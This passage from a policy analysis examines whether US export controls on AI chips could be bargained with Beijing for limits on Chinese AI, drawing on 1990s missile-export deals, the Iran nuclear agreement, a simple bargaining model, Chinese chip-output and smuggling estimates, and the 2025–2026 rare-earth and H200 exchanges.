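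### Satellites, computers and Chinese missile exports

The closest precedent for trading chip controls with Beijing is a series of exchanges between 1991 and 2000. Washington wanted China to stop selling missiles and missile technology, mainly to Pakistan. Its standard was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement under which supplier countries restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China was not a member. A 1990 US law required sanctions on foreign companies that traded in such technology, unless the president waived them.

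| Round | What Washington withheld | What Beijing promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Fast computers, satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, missile technology | To follow the MTCR guidelines | M-11 missiles reached Pakistan in late 1992, by later accounts |
| 1993–94 | Missile technology, and with it many satellites | To export no ground-to-ground missiles above the MTCR threshold | Reports of missile parts and a missile factory for Pakistan |
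| 2000 | Satellite licences, with further sanctions pending | To help no country build nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export rules | New US sanctions in 2001; Chinese rules in 2002 |

In April 1991 newspapers reported that US intelligence had seen launch vehicles for China's M-11 missile in Pakistan. That June the first Bush administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese state companies. One of them sold satellite launches, so it needed US export licences for its customers' American satellites. In November Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing and announced, alone at a news conference, that China intended to observe the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines. A Chinese spokesman then said only that China "may consider observing" them. The foreign minister sent a confirming letter in February 1992, and Washington waived the sanctions in March.

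That September Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which angered Beijing. In November China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to Kan's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015), though she thinks Beijing had probably planned the delivery before the F-16 decision. China and Pakistan denied any transfer.

The sanctions were only one of the pressures on Beijing in 1991. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 Congressional Research Service study, lists three others: China's isolation after Tiananmen, alarm about Iraq's secret weapons programmes after the Gulf War, and fear of losing normal tariffs. China may have made the pledge more out of that fear than to get the satellites.

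The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on eleven Chinese aerospace bodies in August 1993. A 1989 agreement allowed China to launch nine American-built satellites by 1994 at about $40 million to $50 million each, so $360 million to $450 million of business was potentially at stake. Pakistan reportedly paid $98 million for the M-11 missiles. If Beijing had cared only about revenue, it should have given up the missile sales, but Pakistan was also a partner against India.

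Washington was impatient too. Hughes Aircraft and Martin Marietta lobbied hard for satellite exports, and US officials offered to negotiate a waiver within days of imposing the sanctions. In December 1993 the Commerce Department let exporters ship moderately fast computers to China without individual licences, although Beijing had given no new pledge in return. The Congressional Research Service counts this as the end of the curb on computers that Bush had announced in 1991.

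After thirteen months of deadlock, the two foreign ministers signed a joint statement in October 1994. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of exceeding the threshold. A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so under this wording a seller could not claim that the M-11 fell just short. But the pledge covered complete missiles, and Washington had imposed the sanctions over components. In June 1995 the press reported a CIA finding that China had recently delivered missile parts to Pakistan. In 1996 the press reported that China was helping to build a missile factory there.

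In February 2000 Washington stopped processing licences for launches on Chinese rockets. It had a separate grievance, because critics had accused American companies of giving China secrets in 1996 while helping it work out why a rocket had exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*. On 21 November Beijing promised to help no country develop "ballistic missiles that can be used to deliver nuclear weapons" and to publish a list of controlled goods. Less than an hour later the State Department waived sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, resumed work on the licences and offered talks on extending a commercial launch agreement.

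In *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, Scoblic (2000) reports that US officials described the pledge as moderate progress and said the real test would be how Beijing carried it out. Scoblic also gives reasons for the timing that have little to do with satellites. Congress had just granted China permanent normal trade relations, which Beijing may have wanted to acknowledge, and some senators were pushing a bill that would have required tougher sanctions.

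By July 2001 Washington was complaining that China had broken the agreement, and in September Washington sanctioned another Chinese company. The sanctions blocked satellite exports again. Talks that October made no progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *US China Make No Progress Missile Talks* (2001). One dispute was whether Chinese companies could still fulfill contracts signed before the pledge. Beijing published the promised export rules in August 2002, as a senior US official arrived to prepare for a presidential summit.

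Washington gave up little for the pledge. It had agreed only to process licences, not to approve them, and no president issued another waiver for a satellite export to China after 1998. The Congressional Research Service (2003) found that China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000. So Beijing received forgiveness for past transfers but not the business it had expected. The withheld product also lost its value within a few years. By 2007 China was launching European satellites built without American parts, as well as one it had made itself and sold to Nigeria.

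Kan finds that sanctions had some lasting effect. By 2006, Chinese state arms companies under sanctions were asking for American training in export compliance, which she takes as a sign that the sanctions had hurt their business. But between 2004 and 2014, the United States sanctioned one Chinese trader, Karl Lee, or his companies fourteen times for missile-related sales to Iran.

The exchange that came closest to success concerned nuclear exports. The United States and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress barred American companies from selling reactors under it until the president certified China's behaviour. In October 1997 Beijing promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and Clinton signed the certification three months later. China dropped its plan to supply Iran with a uranium conversion plant, though Iran later built one itself from Chinese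 designs. In December 2006 the American company Westinghouse won a contract to sell China four reactors. But in 2004 the head of US military intelligence had said that Chinese companies were still involved in nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran.

### Limits on exports and limits on forces

All these promises concerned what China would sell to others. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 1996 that, as a nuclear power with its own missile force, China had "very little to lose and much to gain" from the pledges, because it could go on modernizing its arsenal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992, recognizes it as one of five states allowed to have nuclear weapons. By promising not to sell M-11 missiles, China lost a customer and some influence in Pakistan. The main limit it accepted on its own weapons program was on nuclear testing, which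 it stopped in 1996 after at least 45 tests.

The exchanges of the 1990s show that Beijing will bargain for relief from US export rules. They are weak evidence of whether it would accept a cap on a capability it considers vital, because compute limits would restrict what China itself could build or use.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran deal of July 2015 is a better test, because a government limited its own strategic programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and agreed to enrich with only about 5,000 of them for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, enough for power stations but far below weapons grade, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. In exchange, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations would lift or suspend the sanctions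 that had cut off many of Iran's oil buyers and most of its access to foreign banks.

The order of events protected both sides. Under an interim agreement reached in November 2013, Iran halted its most worrying enrichment in exchange for modest sanctions relief. The main relief came only in January 2016, after International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors confirmed that Iran had stored its surplus centrifuges and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad.

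Pressure helped bring Iran into negotiations, and other powers joined in applying it. Kan notes that China voted for a fourth round of UN sanctions in June 2010. But pressure alone had not stopped the programme, which grew from fewer than 200 centrifuges in 2003 to about 19,000 a decade later. The talks succeeded after Barack Obama's administration gave up the demand that Iran stop enriching altogether. The deal probably needed both the sanctions and the concession, so supporters and critics of negotiating from strength can each cite it.

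Obama did not have the votes in Congress for a treaty, so he delivered the American sanctions relief mainly through waivers that the president had to renew. In May 2018 Donald Trump stopped renewing them and left the deal, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

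### What the workable exchanges had in common

The Iran deal and China's 1997 nuclear pledge both rested on demands narrow enough to check. Inspectors could count centrifuges, and American intelligence could watch for Chinese engineers at Iranian nuclear sites. In each case the other side knew in advance what it would receive, and the president could deliver it without a new law. Jackson–Vanik met none of these conditions once Jackson had published his emigration quota and Congress had capped the credits. CoCom had no stated terms for lifting its controls. The 1991 missile pledge was so vague that the two governments described it differently on the day Baker announced it.

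But the workable demands may have succeeded because they were easier to accept. Iran had always denied wanting a bomb, so it could accept limits without abandoning any goal it admitted to, and China was only giving up customers. Beijing says openly that it wants to lead the world in AI, so a cap on compute would be a large demand however it was worded.

Chip controls meet one of the conditions, because they rest mainly on Commerce Department rules that a president can ease quickly, as the H200 decision showed. They do not meet the others, because Washington has not told Beijing what limit would end the controls, and a country's computing power is harder to count than centrifuges at two known plants.

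Chips also differ from the sanctions relief offered to Iran. China is already building substitutes for Nvidia's chips, while Iran could not have replaced the world's banks however long the sanctions lasted. Every chip Washington released would add to the compute it was asking Beijing to limit, whereas Iran's oil revenue did not directly add to its enriched uranium. Washington would have to release enough chips to attract Beijing but few enough to keep the cap meaningful, a problem that did not arise with satellites or bank accounts.

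Beijing also saw the United States leave the Iran deal, which China had signed too. A Chinese negotiator would reasonably ask what would protect any relief from chip controls after the next US election. A new president might cancel promised sales, but China would keep the chips already in its data centres. Beijing would therefore want large deliveries early, while Washington would want to hold them back until it had seen the limits working.

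## How long the leverage from chip controls lasts

Both versions of the argument assume that chip controls will still matter to Beijing when talks end, even if the talks take eight years, as the INF process did. The bargaining model used so far can't test this assumption because it has only one round and holds China's prospects fixed.

### A bargain over two periods

Suppose China can expect 0.2 of the advantage from an AI race today but 0.45 some years from now, because its factories will have learned to make good chips in large numbers. As before, avoiding the race is worth 0.1 to each side. Today, both governments prefer any Chinese share between 0.1 and 0.3 to racing. Later, that range is 0.35 to 0.55. The two ranges don't overlap, so no fixed share beats racing for both governments in both periods.

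| China's share under the agreement | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | Both gain | Beijing does better by racing |
| Fixed at 0.4 | Washington does better by racing | Both gain |
| 0.2, rising to 0.45 | Both gain | Both gain |

If Beijing's share were fixed at 0.25, it would sign now and leave the agreement later, when racing would be worth 0.35 to it. A fixed share of 0.4 would keep Beijing in. Compared with racing, Washington would lose 0.1 at first and gain 0.15 later, so a patient government might accept. But Washington would do better to race now and later sign an agreement giving Beijing 0.4, if Beijing still offered those terms.

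The range of deals both sides would accept is 0.2 wide in both periods, so waiting doesn't rule out a deal. But it moves the terms by 0.25 in China's favour, so Washington has a reason to settle early and Beijing has a reason to hold out. If Beijing expects to end up in the middle of the later range, racing now and signing later is worth 0.55 to it over the two periods (0.1 now plus 0.45 later), compared with 0.4 for a permanent share of 0.2 agreed today. Beijing would therefore refuse any permanent share below 0.275, although it would accept as little as 0.1 if it thought only about today.

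In theory, a cap that rises on an agreed schedule solves this. If China's share is 0.2 now and 0.45 later, each side does 0.1 better than racing in each period, and neither gains by waiting. But Washington would keep its promise to raise the cap only if China could do well in a race by then. If the agreement also stopped China from building chip factories, China's expected share in a race would stay at 0.2. Washington would then concede no more than 0.3 and would have good reason to break its promise of 0.45. Beijing would therefore want an agreement that limits its chips but lets it keep building factories, and Washington would see those factories as preparation for leaving the agreement.

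The opposite happens if the controls work as McGuire hopes. If they cut China's expected share from 0.2 to 0.1, the range of shares both sides would accept later is 0 to 0.2. Washington then gains by waiting, and both sides would accept any fixed share between 0.1 and 0.2 in either period. In general, a fixed share can work as long as China's expected share shifts by no more than 0.2, the two sides' combined losses from racing. Whether to tighten first and talk later therefore depends on which way China's expected share is moving, and how fast.

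### What Chinese factories can make

Estimates of Chinese chip output mostly support the view that the American edge will last. They come from McGuire, from David Feith, a former National Security Council official, and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. McGuire and Feith want tighter controls. McGuire published his first set of figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. Feith presented figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in *AI and the American Dream*, his June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

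| Estimator | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025 | Huawei's output of AI compute with Nvidia's | Under 3 per cent, falling to 1 per cent by 2027 |
| McGuire, with Huawei's output doubled | The same | 5 per cent in 2025, 4 in 2026, 2 in 2027 |
| McGuire, May 2026 | China's output with that of US firms | About 2 per cent in 2026 |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Huawei's output with that of the United States | 1 to 2 per cent in 2026 |
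| Epoch AI | Huawei's output with Nvidia's | Under 4 per cent in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, with Chinese-made memory only | The same | Possibly still about 1 per cent through 2028 |

The estimates measure slightly different things. Comparisons with Nvidia's output leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design, and Epoch AI's 4 per cent includes foreign memory that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled in. But no estimate exceeds 5 per cent, and none shows China's share rising before 2028. Chinese output is growing quickly. In McGuire's main scenario, Huawei's production rises from 400,000 AI chips in 2025 to two million in 2027, but its share still falls because Nvidia's output grows faster.

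Memory is the tightest constraint on China's production of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. McGuire reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in 2025, but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of the memory shortage.

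China will take longer to overcome the limits on chipmaking tools. Its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it makes Huawei's processors with 7-nanometre technology, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. McGuire noted that the chips Huawei planned for 2026 had less processing power than its best 2025 chip, and suggested that SMIC was struggling to make the 2025 chip in volume.

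Huawei's past sales also overstate what China can make for itself. TSMC produced nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 without knowing that Huawei was the customer. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (July 2025), Huawei ordered them through two obscure Chinese design firms. Analysts still can't tell how many of the chips Huawei sold in 2025 used dies made in Taiwan.

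The evidence on the other side consists mostly of plans and orders. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips. SMIC wants to raise its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projects a smaller increase, to 60,000 a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, but calculates that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Huawei's dies a month. On those figures, China already has the processors but lacks the memory to go with them, though Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC still loses far more dies to defects than TSMC does.

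In September 2026 Huawei said its next chip, the Ascend 960, would launch in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). McGuire had expected the chip in late 2027 and described it as the first from Huawei to outperform Nvidia's H200. But an early launch is weak evidence that Huawei can produce the chip in volume. Inc. Russia reported the same month that Huawei had raised the price of its current training chip by 60 per cent because components were scarce.

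Forecasts of how long the memory shortage will last vary widely. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030, after which the main limit becomes the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, which are three to four years behind Nvidia's. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology analyst firm Futurum, puts Chinese memory one generation behind. It has the Chinese manufacturer CXMT shipping in 2026 what its Korean rival SK Hynix shipped in 2024, and it expects a chance to catch up in 2028. Futurum compares product dates, whereas Epoch AI estimates quantities, on which leverage over a country's total compute depends.

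If Epoch AI is right, Chinese factories will do little to improve China's prospects before about 2029, and relief from the controls would keep much of its value until then. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than its own factories could provide in any year before 2028 or 2029. An agreement that took as long as the INF Treaty would come well after that.

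### Smuggled and rented chips

China has never relied only on its own factories for compute, so the 2 per cent figure understates how much Beijing has. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The wide range makes that share uncertain, but trade records also point to smuggling on a large scale. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

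Leaks on this scale shrink the American lead more than Chinese chipmaking does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay that supports the controls, cites an Institute for Progress projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate.

Renting chips abroad is the other large leak. ChinaTalk estimated in late 2026 that rented chips supplied two-fifths of China's compute. That estimate comes from a different count than the third Epoch AI attributes to smuggling, so the two can't simply be added. Renting and smuggling can also be hard to separate, as with the Singapore company Megaspeed. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip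 buyer in the Huang scandal*. US officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

Enforcement has been slow. American investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not blacklist it until November 2026, as Raj recounts in *Why has US put Nvidia-linked Megaspeed on trade blacklist?*. In June 2026, Feith described another gap in the controls. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule in May 2025, for months Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's best chips, though their parent companies in China could not.

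Washington can recover some of the leverage it loses when Chinese companies rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, but not what it loses to Chinese chipmaking. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia loses access to them when the licence held by the chips' owner ends. Washington has mostly declined to use this power to cut off rented compute, though the November 2026 rule uses some of it. A smuggled chip stays in China, but only until it wears out or becomes too outdated to be worth its electricity. A Chinese chip factory, with trained engineers and suppliers, would keep producing chips regardless of what Washington did.

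Leaks also leave Washington unsure how strong its position is. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless rules require cloud companies to identify their customers. Beijing knows much more because it can ask its own companies. In Fearon's terms, Washington would be making demands without knowing which demands Beijing could refuse.

### Efficiency and the length of the lead

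Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware is no longer the chokepoint it was. Developers now get large gains from better algorithms, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals despite a shortage of chips. Astral Codex Ten replies that neither DeepSeek's models nor those of Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, show that China uses compute more efficiently. New methods spread or leak between China and the United States, and American laboratories can run them on more chips.

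Both may be right, since they are answering different questions. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, but they don't change the ratio between the two countries' compute. They therefore reduce the controls' value every year if Beijing mainly wants abilities of that kind, but make little difference if it mainly wants to be ahead.

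McGuire's figures suggest that compute alone does not determine how far China lags. He reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute would be about 1.6 years behind, and Astral Codex Ten likewise puts a tenfold advantage at one to two years. But McGuire puts China only eight months behind, the lag expected from a compute advantage of about 2.6-fold. This arithmetic is rough because a country's total compute and its largest training run are different things. Still, distillation, borrowed methods and foreign chips, which are not counted in Chinese output, must be making up much of the difference, and tighter chip controls would reach only some of these.

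Beijing may also have planned for a lead of the size McGuire wants. According to Astral Codex Ten, which bases this mostly on private conversations, Chinese strategists expect to need about ten years to catch up in chips. In the meantime they will accept models one or two years behind America's and try to win by putting AI to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. They would therefore already expect a lead of eighteen to twenty-four months. The essay adds that China can stay calm about this only because its leaders don't believe that AI will soon surpass human intelligence. If they came to believe it, the same lead would frighten them much more and become stronger leverage, even if the number of chips didn't change.

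### Beijing's guidance on buying American chips

The value of relief also depends on whether Beijing would let Chinese companies use it. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of about 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested. Records released by a House committee marked approved orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, the newspaper reported in *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

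Both governments held up the sales. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*, a Russian-language report from May 2026, attributes the delays to customs disputes and Washington's demands to monitor how buyers used the chips. It also says Chinese authorities were directly advising companies to switch to domestic products.

Beijing can usually keep out foreign chips without formally banning them. Rhodium Group describes 2024 energy-efficiency rules that technically barred the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, whether or not anyone enforced them. China's internet regulator can raise security objections to foreign hardware, and official self-reliance criteria identify the products that Chinese suppliers should replace.

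McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, because its companies were too short of compute to turn any away. Washington had just agreed to sell the far better H200, which is consistent with his view, but Beijing held back on the H200 too. Feith suggested that some officials wanted to force Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei, while others were waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or already had better ones through smuggling and offshore access. Burnham concluded in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) that China didn't want the H200.

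Chinese companies' actions since then are hard to explain as a ploy. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips, and gave Huawei early access that it denied to Nvidia. Rewriting software for a different chip takes months of engineering, and companies that have done it have less reason to switch back. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to zero.

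Even so, according to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories were still training their models on Nvidia chips in September 2026 and using Huawei's mainly to run finished models for customers. Relief from the controls has therefore lost less of its value for training than for running models. To attract Beijing, an offer would have to include the training chips that Washington least wants to sell.

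### Does denial speed up indigenization?

Rhodium Group says the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. It thinks the United States could plausibly have kept China dependent on American technology before then, but that afterwards Chinese developers had to prepare for the next restriction even when Washington loosened the last one. Rhodium Group also sees a problem with allowing China to buy better chips whenever Huawei improves, because Beijing would learn that Huawei's progress forces Washington to relax its rules and would support Huawei even more.

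*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole Chinese supply chain. It also argues that the controls have cost chip and equipment companies hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving them less to spend on research. On this account, the controls reduce Washington's leverage by speeding up China's progress and slowing the firms that the US lead depends on.

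Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it. He says self-reliance was party strategy long before 2022, and that selling chips to China now would "subsidize" it. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that a state-directed economy can buy American chips and still develop its own. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes how China organizes its push for self-reliance. One official oversees both the central commission on science and technology and the group that steers money to "bottleneck technologies", and a national network pools computing power across the country.

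Feith's examples show that China didn't need controls to want its own industries, but they are little evidence of whether controls speed up the effort to build them. Chip controls gave Huawei customers by forcing companies that had preferred Nvidia to buy Chinese chips. In early 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all placed orders with Huawei. But controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit what Chinese factories can produce, however many orders they receive. So chip controls could speed up indigenization while tool controls slow it down.

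Huawei already has more orders than it can fill and is raising its prices, so denying China more Nvidia chips would do little to increase Huawei's output this year. But it would give Huawei more money to invest, which could matter a good deal in a few years.

If China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, the controls are not to blame for the loss of leverage, but the leverage still runs out as that industry develops. The two-period example then favours bargaining early. Supporters of the controls often conclude that Washington loses little by waiting, since China was committed anyway, but this holds only if China is also failing. Feith does say that China is failing on the most advanced chips, and that claim needs separate evidence from the one about Beijing's intentions.

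### Observations that would tell the two sides apart

Chinese output after the November 2026 rule is the best available test of whether the rule speeds up Chinese chipmaking. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI did not account for the rule in their forecasts, so those forecasts can serve as a baseline. If SMIC and the memory makers produce far more than forecast in 2027 and 2028, the new pressure has probably sped them up. If they stay close to the forecasts, Beijing was already going as fast as it could. The test may not be clean, because smuggled memory could also raise Huawei's output and Washington may enforce the rule weakly. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, McGuire complained that it had left out a designation that extends the restrictions to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware disagreed in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*,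 since a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced processors.

Comparing products would also help. High-bandwidth memory has been under controls since December 2024, while ordinary memory has faced fewer restrictions. If China replaces foreign suppliers faster in high-bandwidth memory than in ordinary memory, after allowing for high-bandwidth memory being harder to make and Beijing wanting it more, that would support Rhodium Group's view. The same rate in both would support Feith's.

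Orders for Huawei's chips rose after Washington loosened the rules for the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 that December. If denial were driving Chinese companies to Huawei, loosening the rules should have slowed them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei was on course for the largest share of the market. This is some evidence that China is now committed to its own chips. A negotiator in 2027 no longer needs to know whether China would have been equally committed without the 2022 controls, which this evidence cannot show.

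The timing of talks should depend mainly on how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish with Chinese-made memory. If that number is still about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028, which Epoch AI thinks is possible, Washington can negotiate as slowly as it did over the INF Treaty. If Huawei's output grows much faster than that, Beijing will have good reason to prolong the talks.

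## Whether Washington would trade the controls for limits

Even if the chip controls keep their bargaining value until 2029, Washington would still have to choose to trade them for limits on AI. Since mid-2025 it has lifted, suspended or loosened several controls in dealings with Beijing. In return it has obtained rare earths, soybean orders and a claim on part of Nvidia's revenue. The published terms contain no limit on Chinese AI.

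### The rare-earth exchanges of 2025

Carmakers and chip manufacturers depend on rare earths from China. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export several rare earths. That month Washington banned sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China. In mid-May the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Beijing stopped its rare-earth exports altogether.

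Washington retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no obvious military use. In June both governments backed down. Beijing promised to issue rare-earth licences, and Washington lifted its new restrictions and agreed to license H20 sales. Washington also promised, at least implicitly, to hold back new export controls on China, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. The US government later claimed 15 per cent of the H20 revenue.

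A second round began in late September, when Washington issued the affiliates rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to their subsidiaries. Two weeks later Beijing announced much broader rare-earth controls. Copying American rules, they covered goods made in other countries, if those goods contained Chinese rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute at Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. Washington suspended the affiliates rule, and Beijing suspended the most far-reaching parts of its new controls for a year. Trump also cut tariffs, while Xi agreed to resume soybean purchases and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

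In both rounds the two sides mostly gave up restrictions that were a few weeks or months old. Washington recovered minerals that American companies had been buying freely in March, and Beijing recovered most of the access it had just lost.

CSIS overstates the case when it writes that before these years the United States "never treated" export controls as bargaining chips. In the 1990s Washington granted satellite licences in exchange for promises about the missile sales that had led it to withhold them. In 2025, by contrast, the concessions it obtained had nothing to do with the military uses of AI that officials had cited when they introduced the chip controls.

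### The H200 and the summits of 2026

Washington then allowed sales of the H200 to China in December 2025. Unlike the curbs lifted in June, the ban on this chip dated from the Biden administration, so relaxing it weakened the original controls further. Under terms set in January 2026, the Commerce Department would review each sale, require testing in the United States, cap shipments to China at half of Nvidia's domestic sales, and collect 25 per cent of the value.

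Beijing announced no concession in return. Esposito and Sergi record that Trump presented the payment to the US Treasury as the benefit. Even that can't have amounted to much, because none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* treats the permission as a delayed result of Busan, where Trump had suggested that Nvidia talk directly to Chinese officials while Washington acted as "referee".

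| Date | What Washington gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An end to its newest curbs, licences for the H20, an implied pause on new controls | Rare-earth licences |
| October 2025 | Suspension of the affiliates rule, lower tariffs | Suspension of the new rare-earth regime, soybean purchases, action on fentanyl chemicals |
| December 2025 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | A 25 per cent levy on sales, paid to the US Treasury |
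| May and September 2026 | A longer truce and a share in a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs | The same from Beijing, with a joint promise to communicate better about AI risks |

The last row comes from Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, which summarises the results of the summits in Beijing and Washington. Neither summit produced limits on AI, though American negotiators may have brought them up in private.

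### The November rule and the January deadline

The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Washington tightened the controls for the first time in about a year. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already in a data centre can fall under the rule if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers. The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could presumably still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

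The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in a note to clients titled *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. The firm also points out that BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to change that. The rule's legal basis may therefore be open to challenge.

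Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the talks with China, so the people who wrote the rule may see it as something to negotiate over. The timing would allow Washington to soften the final version in exchange for extending the truce. The rule took effect on 19 November, but operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February to obtain a licence. Public comments close on 19 January, nine days after the truce expires. It is not known whether Bessent intends to make this trade.

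Beijing has treated the rule as a breach of the truce. China's commerce ministry said it departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). McGuire wants to tighten the controls and keep them out of negotiations, but Beijing can make them part of the talks by retaliating elsewhere.

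Trump's comments in Shenzhen made the controls look temporary. He told Fox News that in two or three years he would say "go ahead" to sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, because Nvidia would have something better by then. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029. On that timetable, Beijing could get Blackwells by waiting, and Washington would get nothing in return.

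The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour and left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, that the main question was what it would take to extend the truce beyond January, and that the leaders might negotiate up to the deadline. Since then, the Trump administration has announced plans for 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, which it says it could double if talks collapse. Beijing has put export controls on certain advanced robots, and Washington has warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The two leaders' next chance to settle is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that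 Trump has said Xi will attend.

### How past deals affect the price

Washington will find it hard to offer its export controls in a negotiation because it has called them indispensable to national security. It will also find it hard to ask for much more than minerals in return, because it has already given up some controls for minerals. According to Just Security, Xi left Busan knowing that America's security controls were negotiable "if the price is right".

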